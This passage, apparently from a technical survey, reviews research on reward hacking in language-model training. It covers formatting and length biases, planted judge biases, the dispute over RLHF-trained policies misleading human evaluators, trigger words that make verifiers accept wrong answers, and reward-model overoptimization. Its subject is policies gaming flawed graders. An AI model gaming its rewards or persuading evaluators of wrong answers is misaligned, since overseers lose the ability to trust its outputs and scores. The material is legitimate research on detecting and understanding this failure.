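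These effect sizes come from small models from 2023. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models have the opposite preference. But rewards can still depend on surface form. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of reward models that score individual reasoning steps, in which 43% of the policy's reward gain disappeared when the researchers rephrased its responses.

### Bold text and lists

Like length, formatting is easy to vary. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured the style part of the score directly by removing formatting from responses and comparing the two versions. Both versions have the same content, so the quality parts of their scores cancel. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time.

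A reward model can learn such a preference from very little data. The researchers started with about 71,600 preference pairs and removed every pair that contained the formatting being tested. A reward model trained on the remaining data preferred lists 51% of the time, near chance. They then added pairs in which the preferred response had a list and the rejected response was the same text without the list.

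| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The 0.14% is about 100 pairs. Nothing else in the data bears on whether a list is good or bad, so no other pairs counteract these. They are also easy to fit, because the two responses in each pair differ only in the list.

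Zhang and colleagues next trained policies on the biased reward models, starting with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses instead of on scores. The policy wrote five responses to each prompt, and the ones the reward model rated best and worst formed the pair. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-it, already used bold text and lists often, and training with any of the four reward models tested made it use them more. This included the reward model without any added pairs, which had no clear preference for lists when the content was the same. That reward model may have favored something that tends to come with lists, such as length, but the researchers didn't test this.

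The shift was larger when the policy kept generating new responses during training. The researchers compared one pass over 60,000 prompts with three rounds of 20,000, using a different starting model with milder habits. The first round produced about as much formatting as the single pass, and later rounds added more. PPO, which also scores new responses throughout training, produced more formatting than the single pass.

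One likely reason is that the researchers reset the reference policy to the latest policy after each round, so the shifts compound. If each round reached its optimum with the same scores, k rounds would multiply a style's odds by e^(k · ΔS/β), where ΔS is the style's score advantage and β is the KL penalty coefficient. A single round with a coefficient of β/k would have the same effect.

These experiments measure how often formatting appears, but not whether the content got better or worse. They show that the policy moves in the direction of the style part, which is only half of what exponential tilting predicts.

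### Formats that the training data never compared

A reward model can be accurate on every comparison in its training data and still have an arbitrary preference between formats. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens. Suppose the data contains requests for technical articles and requests for advertisements, and each comparison is between a better and a worse response in the same format. If the reward model adds 5 points to every article's score, the gap within each pair stays the same, so the Bradley-Terry loss does not correct the error.

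A bonus that depended only on the prompt would cancel out, but the reward model reads the prompt and response together, so it may attach the bonus to the look of an article. Now suppose a user asks for an advertisement and the policy writes an article on the right theme. The article scores higher whenever

(bonus for articles) − (bonus for advertisements) > (quality of the advertisement) − (quality of the article).

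Wang, Shi and colleagues call such mismatched responses marginal samples. The reward model is guessing when it scores them, because the data never compared an article with an advertisement for the same prompt. A test set built the same way as the training set would not reveal the problem.

One prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. A reward model trained in the usual way scored a technical article at −3.01, an advertisement at −3.15, a personal reflection at −7.50, a diary entry at −7.88 and a poem at −8.50. The 0.14 gap between the first two corresponds to only a 53.5% preference under Bradley-Terry, but with β at 0.04, policy optimization would multiply the odds of the article over the advertisement by e^3.5, or about 33.

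This reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 50,000 pairs covering 20 formats. It generally gave technical articles unusually high scores. Wang, Shi and colleagues write that they looked for the cause because they had noticed policies in commercial products drifting toward one format, whatever the prompt requested. Their controlled evidence, however, consists of reward model scores and rankings. They tested the trained policies on general benchmarks, which don't measure how often a policy writes in the wrong format.

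### Eight planted biases

Biases in an existing reward model are hard to study because they come mixed together and the true reward is usually unknown. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided both problems by adding biases themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and two judges. One judge scored each response against a written list of criteria. The other checked only for a particular feature and added 0.5 to the score if it was present. This bonus is large, since a response counts as successful if the first judge scores it above 0.5.

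The first judge's score stands in for the true reward, although this judge may have its own biases. Because it assesses content, the style part competes with a working quality part in these experiments. This makes it harder for style to determine the outcome than in a region where the reward model is effectively guessing.

The four features were specific words, blessing phrases, explicit self-praise and a specific output structure. The researchers planted each feature in an instruction-following task and a health task, which made eight runs. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses had both passed their thresholds. To make the date less arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

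| Task | Planted feature | Exploited from step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Output structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Blessing phrases | Not exploited | – |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Health | Output structure | Not exploited | – |

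The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, divides the odds that a successful response has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. Within each task, features with a higher ratio were exploited earlier. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training for the real task also reinforces features that accompany success, which makes them common enough to exploit.

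If responses with the feature differ from the others by Δ in their average score from the first judge, their total advantage is 0.5 + Δ. A feature that accompanies failure has a negative Δ and spreads more slowly. For this alone to explain the sevenfold difference in speed between blessing phrases and self-praise in the health task, Δ would have to be about −0.43, which would cancel most of the 0.5 bonus. Something else probably contributed, and the most obvious candidate is how rare each feature was at the start.

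The researchers also use rarity to explain why the policy never exploited two of the features. In GRPO, a group of responses gives no push toward a feature that none of them has. If one response in 1,000 has the feature, only 0.8% of groups of eight will include such a response. With longer training, the policy might have found these features too.

Once exploitation started, most features spread quickly, but the output structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses. When the researchers asked for each feature directly, the untrained model produced the structure in only 66% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 hardly affected the speed. A policy's abilities can therefore limit a style shift more than the strength of the preference does.

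The shift also lowered scores relative to training without a planted bias, by an amount that varied with the feature. On a separate instruction-following test, the policy scored 31.7% before training and 33.3% after training without a planted bias. It scored 27.3% after exploiting the specific words or the output structure, and 23.7% after exploiting self-praise. On the health benchmark, it started at 42.8% and rose to 47.4% without a planted bias. It rose less with the specific words (44.4%) and the blessing phrases (43.2%), and fell to 36.1% with self-praise.

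This damage did not appear consistently on a more general benchmark, in which a language model compares answers. The self-praising policy from the instruction task scored 10.5 there, above the 8.5 of the policy trained without a planted bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also gives higher scores to answers with some of the same features.

### A judge that never saw the story

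Persuasive wording matters more than bold text because it can lead people to accept wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training against a reward model learned from human preferences, made a policy better at convincing people but no better at the task.

In the main task, based on the QuALITY reading-comprehension dataset, the policy received a long story and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B with PPO, once against a reward model trained for this task and once against a general one trained on human preferences between chatbot answers. In a second task, based on the APPS dataset, a policy wrote programs and was rewarded for those that passed the two easiest tests.

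The researchers then hired people through universities and the freelancing site Upwork to judge, under a time limit, outputs from before and after training. They compared the two policies on four measures. Correctness is the share of outputs that were right, and approval is the share the evaluators considered right. The error rate is how often the evaluators were mistaken. The false-positive rate is how often they accepted a wrong output. The researchers calculated it only on items that both policies got wrong, so that a change in correctness could not distort it.

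Approval rose without a matching rise in correctness. The false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. With the general reward model, accuracy on QuALITY fell from about 52% to about 50%, which is chance level for a choice between two answers.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that during training the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, without the story. Neither model could check whether an answer was correct, so the quality part of the score was close to zero by construction, and training could reward only the style of the argument.

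The policy lacked information too, because the code cut the input to a few hundred tokens, far less than a typical story. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both the full and the shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still determined the answer. It did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full text, so its judgment is fairly reliable. A policy that answered every answerable validation question correctly and guessed on the rest would have scored about 57%, so no reward could have raised accuracy much.

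When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy learned to give the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The published checkpoint from which reinforcement learning starts already chose B 88.5% of the time, so most of the habit came from earlier training. Repeating one letter doesn't lower the reward when the reward model can't tell which answer is right, and it explains why accuracy stayed near 50%.

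### What restoring the story changed

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer inputs, and rewrote the prompts so that the policy had to reason before answering and the reward model received clearer instructions. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the full story again.

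| Run | Model and prompts | Story | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2, answer first | Cut for the policy, hidden from the reward model | About 52% to about 50% |
| Repeat of the original | Llama 2, answer first | Cut for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Fell slightly |
| Corrected | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Complete for both | 49% to 72% |
| Information withheld again | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Cut for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Stayed near chance |

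The reward rose in the original, repeated and corrected runs, but accuracy rose only in the corrected run. The last two rows use the same model and prompts and differ only in the story, which has an effect of more than 20 points. Some of the gain within the corrected run may come from the model learning to finish answers within the token limit, because unfinished responses became more common early in training and then rarer again.

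Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy. By that definition, the repeat of the original run showed reward hacking and the last run did not, even though the story was missing from both. The new model, the new prompts or both must explain the difference, but no run changed only one of them. No run restored the story to only the policy or only the reward model either, so the 20-point effect is the combined effect of restoring it to both.

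Exponential tilting nevertheless predicts a stable accuracy near chance when the quality part is zero and the favored style is equally common among right and wrong answers. In that case, a policy can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. The original claim was that people accept more wrong answers, which does not require accuracy to fall. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the arguments from the last run would have misled people more than those from before training.

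They also tested only the general reward model, but they expect the one trained for the task to have the same problem because it had never seen the stories either. They did not retrain on the programming task, where the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code that is hard for people to check. They left these gaps partly because each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days.

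The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long article either, so a judge without the story imitates realistic supervision. They had not prompted the policy to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They defended the shortened inputs as common in popular training software, but agreed that leading AI companies can probably use longer ones. In their view, whether such behavior counts as intended is a matter of degree.

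Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention the hidden story. They add that the earlier debate experiments cited as a precedent gave judges other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether a quotation appeared in the text. A judge with that tool can penalize invented evidence. The reward models in the original study had no such tool, so an invented quotation could receive as much reward as a real one.

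Both sides accept that the reward models had no access to the story, but they disagree about whether this is typical. The original result is a fair warning about training on judgments from people who haven't read the source, if developers commonly do that. If they normally give the judge the source, the corrected run is the better guide, and in that run the policy learned to answer correctly.

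## When repeatable errors stall or collapse training

A style bias changes how a policy writes, often without much effect on how well it answers. Other repeatable errors stop the policy from improving or destroy a skill it already had. The error rate measured before training poorly predicts which of these outcomes will occur.

### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response to a prompt and a few particular wrong ones. At the start, 20% of the policy's responses are correct, 4% are wrong but accepted, and 76% are wrong and rejected. The verifier accepts 4 out of every 80 wrong responses, or 5%, so Youden's J is 0.95.

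Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, relative to the rejected ones:

| Factor on accepted responses | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Share of wrong responses accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 20% | 4% | 76% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 63% | 13% | 24% | 34% | 0.66 |
| 100 | 81% | 16% | 3% | 84% | 0.16 |
| Limit | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

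The verifier is the same in every row. Its error rate rises because the policy stops writing the wrong responses that the verifier used to catch. Once the verifier accepts every response, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from, and the true reward plateaus at 83%, which is the share of accepted responses that were correct at the start.

The share of correct responses never falls in this calculation. By the formula from the robot example, its logarithm grows at a rate of 1 minus the share of responses accepted, which cannot be negative. So if a policy adjusted each response separately, a verifier that accepts every correct response could stall it but not make it less accurate. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so training teaches it general ways of answering. A way of answering that the verifier accepts on every prompt can spread faster than the skill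 needed to solve the problems, and may displace that skill.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compute the true reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each of the 500 steps, the policy answered 64 new problems four times each, so it could not memorize which answers the verifier accepted on a given problem. Both policies started with a true reward of about 0.2, and the researchers set the difficulty so that training with a correct verifier would raise it to about 0.9.

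The researchers planted one error at a time and then tested each policy on 500 new problems:

| Planted error | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts wrong answers at random, half the time | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers at random, half the time | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
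| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delay" means that the true reward lags behind but ends close to the level reached with a correct verifier. OLMo with random rejections fits this definition only loosely, since it was still 13.5 points short at the end.

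Repeatable rejections did little harm because the policies learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every response that a language detector classified as English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that fooled the detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual.

Repeatable false acceptances did more damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-acceptance rate was close to 100% by about step 50, and the true reward stalled as in the worked example.

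A plateau can leave most of the policy's ability intact. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen policy trained on "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 91.0% for the policy trained with a correct verifier. The policy trained on "python" solved 4.0%.

The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but it changed with the starting policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. However, accepting approximate answers made its accuracy collapse at almost every tolerance, perhaps because the model could already produce near misses.

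### Conditional advantage and starting frequency

A policy could add either "Certainly" or "python" to an otherwise correct answer. The policies did roughly that with "Certainly", opening with the word and then working through the sum. But with "python" their whole way of answering changed. They wrote something that looked like code and made up its output, since nothing ran the code.

Egashira and colleagues measure whether this way of answering helps or hurts with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

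C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in Sₜ.

Sₜ is the set of sampled responses that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage calculated from the true reward. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than other responses to the same prompts.

On a prompt the policy solves 20% of the time, a correct response has an advantage of +2 and a wrong one has −0.5. If every prompt were like this, a conditional advantage of 0.27 would mean 31% of responses with the trigger were correct, and −0.13 would mean 15% were.

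To test the measure, the researchers sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo model and looked for three-token phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They trained a separate policy for each of the 30 suitable phrases with a positive conditional advantage, and for about 30 of the 119 with a negative one. In each run, the verifier accepted every response containing the phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

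| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage, even those that were rare at first, became more common along with correct answers, and the true reward plateaued. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common and usually disappeared if they were rare. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without solving the problem.

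It is less obvious why a rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage should disappear, since the verifier always gives it full reward. One explanation is that the policy may learn to add before the phrase becomes common. A response with the phrase earns 1, and a response without it earns, on average, the policy's accuracy. Using the phrase therefore raises the expected reward by about 0.8 when accuracy is 20%, but by only 0.1 when accuracy is 90%. Once the policy can add, it gains little by using the phrase, and correct answers without the phrase replace responses that use it.

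Weakening the "python" trigger gave results consistent with this. When the verifier accepted the word only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and Qwen's true reward began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither policy exploited the error.

Gupta and Joshi say the drop in accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and starting frequency. The four runs don't fit a simple product. The product is 0.033 for "to the result", 0.011 for "add the first", −0.008 for "let me verify" and −0.017 for "reason step by", but the best and worst outcomes both occurred where it was negative. Egashira and colleagues treat the two quantities as separate factors, which fits better. The evidence covers one model, one task and a narrow range of frequencies, and 18 of the runs stopped before their planned 300 steps, mostly because collapsing policies produced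 very long responses.

### A smaller error that did more harm

Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that accepted approximate answers on only one side of the true value. This halved the accepted range, so the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start. But the false-acceptance rate again rose to nearly 100%, and the true reward ended lower than when the verifier accepted errors on both sides, especially for OLMo.

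The researchers suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy towards consistently over- or underestimating. If the true value is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, an imprecise policy does best by aiming at 100, where it has room for error on both sides. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, the safest target is 105. The exact answer still earns full reward but lies at the edge of the range.

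An error can also be hard to exploit because the policy has trouble producing responses that trigger it. When the verifier accepted any response whose length fell within an interval, its false-acceptance rate usually stayed below 30% and training was only slower. The effect was worse for intervals around 300, close to the average response length under a correct verifier.

### Errors without a common trigger

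In the arithmetic experiments, one trick worked on every problem, but many real errors are repeatable and specific to a prompt, like those of the arbitrary scorer from the first section. For example, the test suites for two coding tasks may each accept a wrong program, and the two programs may be unrelated.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such errors affect a policy that writes code. The tasks came from MBPP, a public set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks, using the original tests as the reward in one setting and the extra tests in the other. Each setting had five runs of 400 steps.

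A false pass is a program that earns the reward from the original tests but fails the extra ones. False passes made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no significant trend. Exponential tilting predicts a constant share when correct and wrong programs earn the same reward.

Because of the leak, the original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. The leak did little measurable harm, though. On new tasks, scored with the extra tests, the two policies differed by only 0.20 points, and Zhang's upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points.

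The tests sometimes pushed the policy towards wrong code. Among groups with at least one passing program, 11.9% had only false passes, so wrong programs got all the positive advantage. But the mistakes had little in common. In the task with the most persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. On 9 of 11 such tasks, untrained models already produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often among their false passes as the trained models did. Training selected errors the models were already making rather than teaching them new ones.

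Only about half of the false passes contained real bugs. The others failed the extra tests because those tests were wrong or because of technical problems such as a time limit, so the original tests let through fewer buggy programs than it first appeared.

Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and found no growth in false passes. The evidence is fairly strong for deepseek-coder-1.3b but weaker for Llama-3.2-1B, where the experiment would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, so larger models might still find a pattern that these did not.

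Wrong answer keys are more harmful because they also reject the correct answer. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems labeled with the model's own wrong answers. The labels came from the *Spurious Rewards* experiment in which rewarding wrong answers had raised accuracy. They rechecked the labels and removed 16.4% of the dataset, largely because the supposedly wrong answers were correct.

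Accuracy fell steadily as wrong labels replaced more of the correct ones. It was 1.5 points lower than with clean labels when 10% were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all were wrong. With only wrong labels, the policy did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in the requested box. It was slightly more accurate than the untrained model on a single attempt, but solved fewer problems when given several attempts.

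The policy learned to match these wrong labels. It earned 149% more reward on them than on clean labels, because they were answers it already tended to give. But it found no single behavior that matched the wrong labels on every problem. Learning the wrong answer to one problem teaches little about the next, which may explain why accuracy fell short without collapsing.

The effect of a wrong label also depends on where it came from. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. They also corrected 372 of 600 human-written labels in a dataset of database queries. Five larger models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original labels than when trained on the corrected ones.

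### Majority votes as labels

A policy can also supply its own labels. In majority voting, it answers a problem several times, and each response that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using eight responses per problem.

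At first, the policy improved about as much as one trained on correct labels. Then its accuracy on test problems fell while its reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run, reward accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Reward accuracy is the share of responses that received the same reward the correct label would have given them.

Reward accuracy can start high and then fall during training. Suppose the most common answer is correct on half of the problems, so every reward there is right. On the other half, 25% of responses give a wrong majority answer and 15% give the correct answer. The rewards are wrong for these 40% and right for the remaining 60%, which give other wrong answers. Overall reward accuracy is then 80%. If training makes the policy always give its majority answer, every reward on the second half becomes wrong, and overall accuracy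 falls to 50%.

He et al. prove that repeated training on majority votes makes the policy converge to the first majority answer, provided the majority doesn't change. They checked this by training on single problems with 1,024 responses each. On one problem, the share of the majority answer grew from 12.7% to 39.4% in ten steps and to 99.8% in fifty.

This concentration explains the falling reward accuracy, but not necessarily the falling test accuracy. In the example, the policy would become perfect on half of the problems and lose only its 15% accuracy on the other half. Yet for some models, reward accuracy dropped almost to zero, so the policies must also have started failing problems on which the majority answer had been right.

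Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The difference between 32 and 512 held across three random seeds. Training did not collapse even on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and accuracy on other problems improved. He and colleagues suggest that the policy memorizes the answers when there are only a few problems, whereas a large set changes how it answers in general. Consistent with this, the policy trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32.

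Careful settings delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. The most stable configuration lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data, before collapsing. A small KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

Rewards based on the policy's confidence failed in other ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response favored very short answers, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.

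### Judges that check a list of criteria

To grade answers to open-ended questions, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Wang and colleagues showed, by planting style biases, that a policy can exploit such a judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied errors that judges make without planted biases. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

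Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel. On medical answers generated before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% and wrongly credited 4.8%.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

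wrong share = (weight of newly credited criteria that the panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

These figures are much higher than the judges' overall error rates because they cover only new credits. A criterion that the policy meets tends to stay credited, so it counts once, while an inconsistent judge can wrongly credit the same criterion several times. The share of new credits that are wrong can also rise without more errors, because the policy runs out of real improvements.

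Other results suggest that the weak judge harmed training. Its scores kept rising after the panel's scores had leveled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits under the weak judge.

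The judges made three main kinds of error in similar proportions. They credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, when the response implied the required content without stating it, or when the response merely covered the same topic. The mix barely changed during training, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one. The policy thus led the judge to make more of the same errors it had made from the start.

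A stronger judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves something out. After a policy was trained with a stronger judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the policy's answers, but those who judged overall quality without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Gupta and Joshi also report cases in which policies trained against language-model judges collapsed to near-empty responses.

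### Why J at the start does not predict the end

With random errors, the sign of J determines whether a policy learns, drifts or gets worse. With repeatable errors, a verifier that starts with a high J can do more damage than one that starts near zero. The verifier that rejected English started with a J near zero, and both policies still learned to add. Rewarding a word that appears in few of the policy's wrong answers barely lowers J, but rewarding "python" cut accuracy to 2% or less.

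J counts errors regardless of what they have in common. Five percent of wrong responses could contain unrelated bugs in different programs, or they could all share one word that the policy can use anywhere. J would be the same in both cases, but only the shared word gives the policy a single behavior to learn. J also doesn't measure how good the responses with that word are, which is how "Certainly" and "python" differ.

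The average J over prompts can be positive even though training makes the policy worse on many problems. With majority voting, for example, J is 1 on a problem where the most common answer is correct. Where that answer is wrong, J is negative, because the verifier rejects every correct response and accepts some wrong ones. A negative J doesn't guarantee a collapse, though. In Zhu and Kang's runs with only wrong labels, J was negative on every problem, yet single-attempt accuracy ended slightly above where it started.

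Gupta and Joshi note that there is a theory of random errors but not yet one of errors that a policy can exploit. Measuring J again late in training would show that the scorer no longer separates good responses from bad ones, but not how much the policy has lost. J falls to zero when the policy in the worked example levels off at 83%, and also approaches zero when nearly every response contains "python" and almost none is correct.

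## Heavy optimization and thin data coverage

The triggers in the previous section appeared in some of the policy's responses from the start. Reward models also make errors on responses that the policy rarely writes before training. They learn from comparisons between fairly ordinary responses, while optimization favors whichever responses score highest, and these may be unlike any in the comparisons. The stronger the optimization, the more often the policy produces responses for which the reward model has little training data.

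### The overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect with GPT-3 models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true reward and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized a policy against each one using best-of-n or PPO. The true reward rose at first, then fell as optimization continued.

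If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n,
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats (units of natural logarithm) for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, at about 10 nats.

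Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true reward fell off more slowly. With a larger policy, the true reward did not peak much earlier. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so the same number of nats represents different amounts of optimization under the two methods. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, because the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may be sensitive to training settings.

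With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were close to chance, and optimizing against them gained little true reward.

Independent noise can't explain the decline. With normally distributed noise, as in the equations of Wen and colleagues, only a fraction of a response's score advantage is real, but that fraction is never negative. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep raising the score at lengths where extra text no longer helps. They did not test this interpretation of the curves separately.

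### How much optimization the data can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, which train without a reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The data contain M comparisons, and a fraction q of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. A policy with divergence K can then gain at most

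σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2qM))).

The second term in the minimum comes from limited coverage. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data carry no information about any other response, so choosing one gives an average true reward in expectation. The policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response that the data cover. If there are N of these and their rewards are normal draws, the best exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log N). If M is 300,000 and one response in 1,000 is relevant, the two terms are equal at a divergence of 6.4 nats, roughly that of best-of-1,600, and further optimization can't raise the bound.

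To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward that best-of-n reached grew linearly with √(log M). This fit much better than linear growth with M or √M, though for the smallest model log M fit about equally well. Under either rule, additional data has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million raises √(log M) by only 41%.

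These experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy rather than training one. The theory also treats responses as unrelated, whereas a real reward model generalizes from the responses in its data to others, sometimes correctly. The theory's bound limits how much a policy can gain, but not how much it can lose.

### Coverage and small average errors

Offline reinforcement learning, which works from a fixed dataset, has a formal condition for limiting that loss. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, state it for language models, taking the reference policy as the source of the data. Global coverage requires a constant C such that, for every policy π, prompt x and response y,

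π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C.

Local coverage requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

The ratio matters because it converts an average over the data into an average over the new policy's responses. If e(x, y) is the size of the reward model's error, after removing any constant offset for each prompt, then

E_π[e] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · e] ≤ C · E_ref[e].

Regret is the true reward lost relative to the best policy. If a policy maximizes the learned reward, and both it and the best policy satisfy the condition, its regret is at most 2C times the average error. This is because the learned reward can overestimate that policy's true reward by at most C times the average error, and underestimate the best policy's by at most the same amount.

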